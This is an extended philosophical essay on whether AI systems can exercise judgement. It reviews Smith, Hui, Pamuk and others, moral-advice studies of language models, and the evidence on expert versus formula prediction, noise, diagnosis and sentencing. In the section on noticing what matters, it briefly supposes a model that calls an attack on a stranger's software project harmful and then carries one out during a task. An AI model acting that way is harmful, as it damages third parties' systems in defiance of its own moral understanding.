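In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith, who held a chair in AI at the University of Toronto, made the fullest case that computers do not judge. He argued that they only reckon, meaning that they manipulate representations, however skilfully, without commitment to the world those representations describe. He defined judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Mitchell, a computer scientist who had known Smith for thirty years, explains in the tribute *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded. Someone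 dispassionate in this sense can still care about the world.

The argument begins with how anything comes to count as an object. Early AI programs worked with a world that their programmers had already divided into separate things with definite properties. Brian Cantwell Smith thought this skipped the hardest part of intelligence. The number of islands in an archipelago, for example, depends on how big an outcrop must be to count, and nothing in the sea settles that. He called making such divisions "registering" the world, which means making sense of it as objects with properties in a way that supports one's projects, so a ship's pilot and a botanist might reasonably register the same rocks differently.

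He thought trained networks had made real progress here. They start from an enormous amount of detail, such as the pixels of a photograph, and find weak patterns across it without being given a definition of what to look for. But he objected that they are not committed to the world, and he set several conditions for such commitment.

A committed system must be directed at things themselves, which takes more than causal contact. Suppose a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the file goes to the wrong one. Brian Cantwell Smith argues that the computer could not even in principle recognize the error, because it cannot distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that fits the description at that moment.

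The system must also distinguish a thing from its representation and go by the thing when the two disagree, which he called deferring to the world. A referee watching a replay knows that her verdict must fit what the ball did, even if the camera angle suggests otherwise. She can also distinguish what is actual from what is only possible and from what is impossible. If two cameras seem to show the ball in different places at the same instant, she concludes that at least one picture is misleading, because a ball can't be in two places at once.

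Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a system that takes an object to be an object must care whether it has got the object right, and must take itself to be a knower. He wrote that computers represent the world in ways that matter to people, but that nothing matters to the computers: "They don't give a damn." He concluded that no past, current or prospective approach to AI had begun to address how to build judgement, though he did not claim that only human beings could ever have it. Mitchell thinks this conclusion still holds. Language models can talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have no self for which anything is at stake, and they learn from text in which people have already done the registering.

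The USB example proves less than it seems to, since the two sticks may look identical and a hurried clerk could fall for the same trick. Unlike the computer, the clerk would regard the copying as a mistake when she found out, because she meant the other stick, and she would go to look for it. But an AI agent that learns of the swap can now do much the same, by reporting that the file went to the wrong place and trying to recover it. Brian Cantwell Smith could answer that it makes no difference to the agent where the file ends up. His argument would then depend entirely on the condition that something must be at stake, which is the condition he explained least.

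Keer (2022) has a similar difficulty in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a sympathetic review of the book. She cannot tell when Smith is sketching a specific mechanism and when he is leaving room for a future theory. She also notices that he uses "judgement" both for the ability to take objects as objects and for what people lack when they ignore consequences or justice. These are very different abilities. A two-year-old who wants her own teddy bear, and refuses an identical one, already cares about a particular object, but she is too young to judge questions of justice. If Smith is right, machines lack something that even toddlers have, but supplying it might not make them wise, and they might do well without it.

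### Hui's Kantian test

The philosopher Yuk Hui draws on Kant to reach a similar conclusion. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine succeeds if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. Some researchers have adapted the game into a "Moral Turing Test", in which the answers concern right and wrong. According to Roome's *Book Review* of *Kant Machine* (2026), Hui thinks imitation is the wrong thing to test, and he proposes a "Kantian Moral Test" to assess whether a machine is capable of being moral.

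Kant distinguished acting morally from merely acting as morality requires. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation does what morality requires, but not because it is right. For Kant, a full moral agent is autonomous, which means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason. In Yuk Hui's view, as summarised from an interview in *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (Erasmus School of Philosophy, 2026), a machine cannot by definition have such autonomy, because it always follows rules that someone else imposed on it. Moral action also requires reflecting judgement, the search for a concept that nobody has yet supplied, and Hui thinks this resists complete calculation.

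Hui sees AI as more than a set of fixed instructions. He accepts that machines which correct themselves through feedback increasingly behave like a spider, which can lose two legs, regain its balance and walk on, rather than a clock, which stops when it loses a gear. But he denies that this makes them human, and he doubts that more data will produce understanding. He cites Jorge Luis Borges's story of Funes, a man who cannot generalise because he forgets nothing.

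However, if machines cannot be autonomous by definition, then nothing a machine does can be evidence for or against Hui's view. People also get their first moral rules from others. For Kant, what matters is whether a person can examine an inherited rule and accept or reject it for a reason, so the origin of a machine's rules cannot by itself determine whether the machine is autonomous.

In *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, Dumouchel (2019) makes the requirement easier to apply by stating that an agent acts morally only if it could have acted immorally. The "moral machines" of 2019 could not have done so, because they had to follow the ethical rules in their programs. Current language models can break the rules their developers give them. But this may be only a malfunction, so Kant would ask whether the model rejected the rule for a reason.

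### Killing for the right reasons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without direct human control. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to them that better engineering could not remove. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), an essay by the philosopher John Danaher, sets out their opening argument. The three argue that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement because people would first have to codify it as an exhaustive list of principles, which is impossible.

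Purves and his co-authors mostly defend the claim that nobody can codify moral judgement. They draw on John McDowell, who argued that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes seem wrong, and on Jonathan Dancy, who denied that moral judgement consists of general principles. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles often grant that using them takes judgement, which is Kant's regress again. Purves and his co-authors rely largely on Dreyfus for the claim that machines need a code.

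In their second argument, Purves and his co-authors grant that a weapon might do well without judgement. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and misreads the battlefield, and so picks a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. A weapon that cannot weigh moral reasons picks one 5 per cent of the time. They reply that the weapon still does not act for the right reasons, and that this matters in itself. They compare it to a soldier who keeps to the rules of war but fights because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, and to a sociopath who kills only legitimate targets but does not care about moral reasons. Most people would object to an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths, even if they shot accurately.

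These authors favour accounts on which an agent acts for a reason only if it has something like a belief that the consideration counts, or if the consideration at least strikes it as salient. They deny that AI can have either attitude, and so argue that machines do not judge. Unlike Brian Cantwell Smith's argument, theirs tries to explain why this matters when the results are good.

One reply is that human soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022), by the philosopher Garry Young, argues that it is therefore better to send weapons that cannot act for a wrong reason than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. This assumes that acting for a bad reason is worse than acting for no reason, and bad enough to outweigh the value of all the soldiers who act for good ones. The comparison with sociopaths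 suggests that people also find the absence of reasons disturbing.

Purves and his co-authors allow that a weapon's better record could outweigh their objection. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to distinguish soldiers from children would face an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the discriminating mine chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons. They add that this mine might still be preferable, since ordinary mines kill indiscriminately. If it spares the children, it seems hard to believe that its lack of reasons should matter much.

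### Do arguments about rules reach trained networks?

When the uncodifiability argument was new, Danaher made the natural objection that a programmer needn't write down any moral principles, because a machine can infer them from a large set of sample cases. Language models have since made his point much stronger. Nobody gave them a list of the considerations that bear on breaking a promise, yet they can discuss a promise in detail.

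McDowell's claim that moral judgement cannot be codified was about principles that someone could state and apply. A trained network does not need such principles, so his claim gives no reason to think that it cannot judge. A defender of the argument against machine judgement might reply that the network is itself a very long code, since its developers can print out every number in it and a clerk with enough time could work out its answers by hand. But if those numbers codify whatever the network does, then a complete physical description of a brain would codify a person's judgement. It would follow that either people do not judge or moral judgement can be codified after all. A network may still answer badly in unfamiliar cases, but only testing can show that.

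Dumouchel's argument partly survives the change. He separates three things that people call judging: applying a rule, recognising whether a rule applies, and discovering a new rule in an example that existing rules would exclude, as a court does when it sets a precedent. He thought the systems of 2019 were good at applying rules, had much more trouble recognising whether a rule applies, and could not discover new ones. He thought this was partly because a system that learns by reinforcement gets better at what it already does but never gains another point of view on it. Human beings, each with a body and a place in the world, have different points of view and learn from contradicting one another.

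A language model can argue several sides of a question, which weakens this explanation. The worry about uniformity remains, since a single model may answer millions of people. Dumouchel thought the limit reflected people's preference for obedient machines over machines that change their minds, and he did not consider it absolute.

Brian Cantwell Smith's argument is unaffected, since he wrote it with trained networks in mind. Hui's argument depends on what "rules" means. Developers choose which behavior to reward in training, which might count as imposing a rule, but they do not write the rule by which a model answers a particular question.

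### Pamuk's objections

In a 2023 reply to Brian Cantwell Smith, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk found his conception of judgement attractive but very demanding. People often fail to deliberate fairly or take responsibility for what they conclude. Smith admitted as much about current public debate, but took comfort that people still complain about it, because he thought this showed they remember the standard. Pamuk was not reassured. If people regularly fall short, their mere capacity for judgement is a poor reason to keep them in charge of a decision. One would need to know how often they use it well, what happens when they do not, and whether a machine's errors would be worse.

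This objection is to what he inferred from his account of judgement, not to the account itself. He held that unless a system is genuinely intelligent, people should use it only if they are prepared to take responsibility for every piece of data and every inference along the way. That would rule out most uses of a large network, because nobody can follow its inferences one by one. Pamuk suggested that people may not need AI to be committed to human survival if its reckoning is good enough at securing that survival. A good record may not show that the reckoning is good enough, because the record comes from situations that have already occurred, and commitment is supposed to help in situations that nobody anticipated.

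She also pointed out that Brian Cantwell Smith never defended the existentialist view of ethics his standard depends on, which values authentic engagement with the world. A utilitarian thinks the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, and that finding it is a matter of information and calculation. A machine may do this better than people, who are biased partly because they are so involved in the world. A follower of John Rawls might likewise want an algorithm to work out which policy does most for the worst off.

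Utilitarians still need judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as well-being and how to compare one person's with another's before the calculation can start, much as Stader's cook has to decide how salty the cake should be. But this does not show that the machine doing the calculation must have judgement too.

Brian Cantwell Smith feared that people would use reckoning systems in situations that require judgement. Pamuk's remaining objection, and the most useful one for anyone who has to act, is that Smith gave no test for identifying those situations. Many jobs that people do may need only reckoning, and a task may start to look like reckoning only after a machine does it well, as happened with calculation.

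### Politics as the boundary

Pamuk found material for a test in *The Political Philosophy of AI*, by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. Coeckelbergh follows Arendt in holding that people develop judgement through political life, by imagining how a shared world looks to others. This sets an even higher standard than Brian Cantwell Smith's, because a machine would have to recognise that other people share the world, and to understand their perspectives while deliberating with them. Coeckelbergh's view also fills a gap in Hui's account, which Roome criticises for placing moral reasoning inside a single rational mind, although people form their character slowly and in company.

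Pamuk suggests that one could infer from Coeckelbergh's account that political decisions require judgement while purely technical ones need only reckoning, though Coeckelbergh does not draw this boundary himself. Choosing the quickest route for a replacement bus, for example, would be technical. Deciding whether the bus may leave four evening passengers with a two-hour wait would be political, because it settles whose inconvenience counts and the passengers might reasonably object.

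This test is better than Brian Cantwell Smith's because one can ask who a decision affects without first settling what machines are. But Coeckelbergh thinks that the problems AI raises are almost always political, and Pamuk accepts that on this view most decisions involving AI, if not all, would require judgement, so the test would not much help an official decide what to automate. People also disagree about whether a decision is technical, and calling it technical is a familiar way to keep opponents out of it. The test is most useful as a warning that somebody should be able to contest a decision even if it looks like arithmetic.

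It is also of little use for judgements that are not political, such as whether a friend wants advice or company. Pamuk notes that political judgement in Arendt's sense is rare even among citizens, many of whom vote by narrowly calculating their self-interest from poor information. Her complaint that the standard is too high for people therefore applies to this test too.

### Seven fault lines

A more recent argument that machines do not judge is based on how language models work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a walk on a graph. Each point is a token, which is a word or part of a word. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. On this description, nothing in a step marks a continuation as true, so the model produces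 false and correct answers in the same way.

The paper then compares seven stages of human judgement with their counterparts in a model and finds a "fault line" at each stage. People start from perception and social contact, parse a situation, and draw on memory and learned concepts. Emotions and goals direct them. They reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty, and reach a verdict that reflects their values. A model starts from text, divides it into tokens, and computes statistical associations.

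Several of these are really claims that models judge badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models may miss a threat or sarcasm in a transcript, and that they perform worse when reasoning about unfamiliar causal relationships. Better models can overcome such failures, and they concede that newer models detect sarcasm better. The claim that models lack any genuine reasoning is harder to defend now that, as Mitchell notes, AI has won gold medals in mathematics competitions. She counts that as reckoning, but it is reasoning of some kind.

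The claim about uncertainty is also too strong. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, people can withhold judgement, whereas a model must always predict. A model must produce a next token, but its tokens can form a request for more information. They call such statements linguistic constructions that reflect no internal signal of confidence. Researchers can test whether a model's requests match the information it lacks, which can't be determined from the architecture alone.

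The fault lines concerning motivation and value remain, and they come close to Brian Cantwell Smith's condition that something must matter. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are also concerned about the user's judgement. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it. They say that this does not depend on error rates and persists even when the answers are accurate.

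### Moral advice from a model

Models have beaten physicians at difficult simulated diagnoses, but a diagnosis usually has an answer that someone can check. Moral advice is closer to the cases that rules do not settle. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

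This is a problem for anyone who claims that people can easily see that machines judge badly. It is weaker evidence that the advice was good. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on people's ratings of its answers, so one would expect people to rate it highly. Appiah was writing a newspaper column, which also has to interest readers who do not share the problem.

An earlier study by Aharoni and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave American adults ten pairs of passages on why an action was or was not wrong. University students had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The readers, who did not yet know a machine was involved, rated GPT-4's passages more highly. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

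*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which has a co-author at Google DeepMind, shows how much such ratings depend on what readers believe. The study collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two OpenAI models. Some scenarios had no moral content, some were impersonal dilemmas such as diverting a runaway trolley, and some were personal dilemmas such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed who had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

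The readers identified the author correctly 64 per cent of the time with the older model and 71 per cent with the newer, so neither model passed for human. In scenarios without moral content, readers agreed more with the human answers. In personal dilemmas they agreed more with the machines' answers, though the difference was statistically clear only for the newer model. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. To identify the author, they relied on clues such as length, typing errors and the use of "I". When the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add errors, readers were worse at telling who had written them.

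Both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, which was years out of date when the study appeared, so the results do not show what current models can do. Readers disliked answers they thought came from a machine, which shows that agreement is a poor measure of moral judgement. Hui would reject the whole method because it measures how acceptable people find an answer, not where the answer comes from.

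Comparing a model with average opinion also fails to show whether it can judge. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two models' predictions with the ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models rated good actions as better than people did, and bad ones as worse. These are failures of prediction, but not necessarily of judgement, because a model could judge well and still differ from the average. It could also predict opinion perfectly without judging anything, like the pundit who foresees a penalty.

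### Noticing what matters

Aristotle's account suggests a harder test. Someone has to notice the considerations in a case before anyone can weigh them, and most tests of models supply them in advance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In their assessment, only one paper made a model extract morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 scored them against a reference answer, although reasonable people often disagree about the right answer to a moral question.

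Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure more than whether a model can predict people's moral verdicts. They compare such a model to one that predicts people's answers in arithmetic, which would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, without thereby understanding arithmetic. So they asked six models and a group of lay people to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other lay people then compared the answers in pairs.

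The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, such as one in which a doctor has enough medicine for only one of two patients. None of the models did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and several did better. Four models were better at identifying what further information would help, which counts against the claim that models cannot detect when they lack information.

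For the second experiment the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded words, and added irrelevant details. Three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat) now did significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. The gaps were modest, and even with the largest, a reader would be expected to prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the lay person's about 41 per cent of the time. No model differed significantly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

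The drop fits the view that models do well when someone else has already noticed what matters. But the published cases may have been in the models' training data, so the experiments do not separate the effect of familiarity from that of irrelevant detail. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first answer, which gave the people an advantage. The second experiment added professional philosophers, who did no better than lay people on any task. Either philosophical training does not help with such cases, or lay readers cannot recognise when it does, in which case their ratings of the models are also less informative.

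All six models are old, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones detect. But newer models could fail in similar ways. If a researcher gave one a pile of results to summarise, it might write up the first pattern it found and miss the most important one.

Choosing the key finding takes judgement, because no rule determines which result matters most. If the model often chose wrongly, that would be good evidence that it judges badly in this kind of work, but no evidence that it isn't judging. A new research assistant may have the same faults, and her supervisor would tell her to improve her judgement.

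Judgement requires acting on what matters as well as noticing it. A model might, when asked, describe an attack on a stranger's software project as harmful, and then carry out such an attack during a task.

Snoswell and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict its ability to act on them. In Aristotle's terms, a model that fails to act on what it understands has a kind of understanding but lacks practical wisdom, which commands action. Brian Cantwell Smith could take this gap as a sign that right and wrong do not matter to the model. But people also do things they know are wrong, and we do not conclude that they cannot judge. The gap would support Smith's claim only if it persisted however developers trained their models.

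### Training for judgement

Developers now say they want to close this gap by training for judgement. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. It argues that instructions cannot cover every situation, and that a more capable model needs judgement where they don't. It is also exploring how to teach models why the principles matter. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic likewise prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, although it keeps a short list of things Claude must never do. One of its arguments is that a model trained to follow a rule even where the rule helps nobody may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the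 person it is talking to.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that if developers want a machine that is both good and able to help with almost anything, it will have to make moral judgements of its own. This is largely the reverse of what Dumouchel expected, though both companies keep firm limits around the judgement they ask for, and OpenAI puts faithfulness to what people intend first among its values. Neither company's document is evidence that the training works.

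Suppose a future model notices what matters in a case full of irrelevant detail, asks for what it does not know, and gives reasons for its verdict. It changes its mind when somebody offers a better argument, but not when somebody merely insists. It acts on its verdict even when nobody is checking. If it did all this for a few years in unfamiliar situations, it would be unreasonable to say that it judged badly. The uncodifiability argument would also have failed, because its conclusion, that no machine can do this, would be false.

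The model's success would not show that anything mattered to it. Developers would have trained it on what people write when things matter to them, and then rewarded it for acting accordingly, so we would expect it to act much the same whether or not it cared. Researchers might look inside the model for a difference, but nobody has a theory of what caring would look like there. Brian Cantwell Smith's claim could still be true, but it would no longer help anyone predict what the model would do.

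Even if a model could judge, it would not be answerable in every way that a person is. It could explain a decision and admit an error, but it could not pay compensation or lose a licence. A passenger stranded by a bus timetable the model had written would therefore still have to complain to the council.

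## Is human judgement good enough to defend?

Zeynep Pamuk's complaint that people often judge badly raises the question of how badly, and compared with what. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, mostly by comparing experts' predictions with a formula's, and the formula has usually been at least as accurate.

### Experts against formulas

The earliest comparison of human and mechanical prediction known to Grove and Meehl (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996) dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. For each, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, pointed towards success or failure. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at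 predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the question its standard form in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compares two ways of using a file of facts about a person to predict what will happen to them. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the facts into a prediction, so anyone who applies it gets the same result. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In all but one, the formula did as well as the experts or better. He scored the exception for the experts, but it contained a statistical error and was really a draw.

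In one of these studies, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades. They had test scores, school records, an interviewer's notes, personality and interest questionnaires and an eight-page form about each student's life, and they met each student in person. A formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

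In another, psychiatrists predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of those who did not improve. The psychiatrists' figures were 52 and 49 per cent. Many items on the scale were vague clinical impressions of the kind psychiatrists were used to forming, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined them.

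William Grove later gathered 136 studies on medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training, bankruptcy and much else. He and Meehl counted one method as better only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By this rule, the formulas did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 64 showed no clear difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage in accuracy at about 10 per cent.

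The draws are weak support for the experts, because in most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The eight studies that the experts won had no task or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect that chance and extra information explain those wins. Experience and years of training made almost no difference to how experts compared with formulas. This counts against Aristotle's advice to trust experienced people who cannot prove what they say, at least about predictions.

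Grove's analysis excluded comparisons in which experts could decline to predict but the formula had to cover everyone, because the experts might have avoided the hardest cases. This was a fair way to compare accuracy, but it left out the ability to recognise when one cannot tell, which is also part of good judgement.

A defender of judgement could rightly object that all these studies tested prediction, which is a different activity. A parole board has to decide whether a prisoner ought to go free, and his chance of reoffending is only part of that. But if the board's members are bad at estimating that risk, their decision still rests on a bad estimate, however wisely they weigh it against the prisoner's interest in freedom.

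### Knowing what to look for

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas could beat experts. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes how the University of Oregon chose graduate students in psychology. An admissions committee had rated the applicants, and several years later the teaching staff rated how the students had turned out. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. A formula that gave equal weight to each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the staff's ratings. The committee's figure is imprecise because it came from only 23 of the 111 students, but the pattern was typical.

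Equal weights also did better than weights fitted statistically to half of the students and tested on the rest, which reached 0.38. With so few cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes therefore thought that the important thing was to know which facts to use and whether each was a good or bad sign. One of his formulas predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 couples who said they were happy, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

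Dawes explains these results by arguing that people are good at picking out the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation based on the doctors' own observations did predict survival.

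This result is more favourable to human judgement than the count of wins and losses alone. The formula depended on the ability to notice particulars, which Aristotle valued most in practical wisdom and which only people had at the time. Dawes compares this ability to the skill of a chess grandmaster, who considers no more moves than a lesser expert but knows which ones to consider.

It would be wrong, however, to conclude that the experts had a deeper understanding that the tests missed. The critic Robert Holt suggested that understanding a patient might matter more to clinical judgement than predicting what the patient will do. Dawes answered that understanding should bring at least some ability to predict. A psychiatrist who claims to understand a patient but predicts no better than an outsider with a checklist has to explain what that understanding consists of.

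### Noise

Researchers also tried replacing experts with equations that imitated them, fitting each equation to an expert's past predictions and then using it on the same cases. In one study of psychiatric diagnosis, the equations did better than 26 of the 29 clinical psychologists they imitated. The usual explanation was that experts apply their own policies unevenly, whereas an equation applies a policy the same way every time. Dawes found that this could not fully explain the result, because equations with random weights of the correct sign did about as well as the imitations, although they too had the advantage of consistency, as any fixed equation does.

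The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein wrote *Noise* (2021) about inconsistency in judgement. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, whereas bias is error in one direction. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book, illustrates the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter all over the target. Kahneman, who had studied bias for most of his career, explains in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that he took up noise after finding how much insurance underwriters differed when they judged the same thing, and how little anyone knew about this variation.

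The two kinds of error add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, so noise squared is their variance. Suppose the right sentence for an offender is 6 years in prison, and five judges who read the same file give 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years.

| Sentence in years | Squared distance from the judges' average (5) | Squared distance from the right sentence (6) |
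|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **5** |

The judges' average is one year too low, so the bias is −1 and its square is 1. Adding the variance, which is 4, gives 5, the same as the average in the last column. The squared bias and the variance always add up to that average, because the judges' differences from their own average cancel out.

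In this example, noise causes four times as much error as bias, although people usually complain about bias. A machine that gave this offender 7.5 years every time would always be wrong, but its mean squared error would be 2.25, less than half the judges'.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* lists the three forms of noise that the book distinguishes. Level noise arises because some judges are more severe than others across all their cases. Pattern noise arises because individuals respond differently to particular cases, so that one judge may be harsh on burglars and another on fraudsters. Occasion noise is a single person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

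Occasion noise is the hardest kind to defend. If a judge would have given the same offender three years on Monday and five on Thursday, with no new facts or arguments, she cannot attribute the difference to her attention to the case. Pattern noise is less clear-cut. A judge who notices something important that her colleagues miss will give an unusual sentence in that case, and her sentence will add to the measured noise.

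The equation also depends on value judgements. Squaring the errors makes one error of four years count as much as sixteen errors of one year. It also gives two years too many in prison the same weight as two years too few, though many people think it worse to punish someone too much. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept in the book that the equation does not properly apply to judgements of what someone deserves, because there is no agreed true value against which to measure error. They think one can still measure the noise, just as someone looking at the back of a target can see how widely the shots are scattered without knowing where the bull's-eye is.

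### Doctors and a diagnostic machine

Most of the formulas that Meehl and Dawes discussed could only add up facts that people had chosen. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a medical system built on language models, also chooses which facts to gather. Its AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, question one another's proposals and decide which test to order next, taking its cost into account. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the company's comparison of the system with human physicians, which appeared in *Science* in October 2026.

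The comparison used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO and the physicians had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis, rather than reading the whole case at once. MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of cases. Physicians were right in 22 per cent without reference materials, and in 36 per cent when they could use textbooks and search the internet. On a second set of cases, from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

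The condition with reference materials matters because Microsoft's earlier test did not allow them. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 physicians in that test got 19.9 per cent right. They could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, so the test did not fairly represent how doctors work. The newer figures show that reference materials helped but that a large gap remained.

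The physicians were still at some disadvantage because they were generalists. Critics cited by Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24 say that a real hospital would send such cases to specialists or a team. The journal also tends to publish unusual cases, on which generalists have little practice. This second problem applies less to the emergency cases, where the system was also well ahead. The test was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study at a hospital in Boston.

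MAI-DxO undermines much of the support that defenders of experts could find in Dawes. Deciding which question to ask next is part of knowing what to look for, and the machine did it better than the physicians. People had still done some of the noticing. The system's information about a patient's skin, for example, came from a record that a doctor had written after looking at the patient. But the doctors in the comparison got their answers in the same way, so this does not explain why they did worse.

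The doctors who treated these patients eventually settled on a diagnosis, so the researchers had an answer to check against. A patient diagnosed with the wrong disease would take little comfort in hearing that the physician showed fine judgement.

### Sentencing and the average judge

The accuracy of a criminal sentence is hard to test because nobody can look up the correct one. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) reports a University of Haifa study that attempted to test it anyway. 123 retired judges and three families of language models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with no examples, with a few examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and were closer to the judges'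 average than the judges' own sentences were.

The researchers admit that the correct sentence is unknown and describe the average as a conservative benchmark. They argue that if the models beat the judges even by this standard, they are "closer to any plausible ground truth". The argument is partly right. In the example of the five judges, a model that always gave the average of 5 years would have a smaller mean squared error than the judges whatever the right sentence was, because it would have the same bias and no noise. A court that only wanted to remove scatter would do better to use the judges' average than a judge picked at random.

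But a model that is only close to the average has no such guarantee. Suppose a model always gives 4 years. It is one year from the average, whereas the judges' own sentences are 1.6 years from it on average. If the right sentence is 5 years, the model's squared error is 1 and the judges' is 4, so the model is much more accurate. If the right sentence is 7 years, the model's squared error is 9 and the judges' is 8. The model is now less accurate because the judges as a group were too lenient and the model is even more lenient. So the claim about "any plausible ground truth" does not follow from closeness to the average alone. We would also need to know that the average was nearly right, or that the model did not err further in the same direction.

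Measuring judges against their average also counts disagreement as error, whatever the reasons for it. One of the five judges may have given 2 years because she thought a long sentence would end the offender's only chance of steady work. Another may have given 8 because the crime was carefully planned. If the law lets judges weigh both considerations, each may have a good reason for differing from the average. Yet a third judge who gave the average sentence of 5 years without reading the file properly would be counted as making no error.

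The spread still does harm, even if each judge could defend her sentence. An offender does not choose his judge, and he has a serious complaint if he spends six more years in prison because of who was on duty that week. People who call such differences "judgement" owe him an explanation of why he should bear them. The Haifa result is good evidence that models would reduce the spread, but weak evidence that their sentences are more just.

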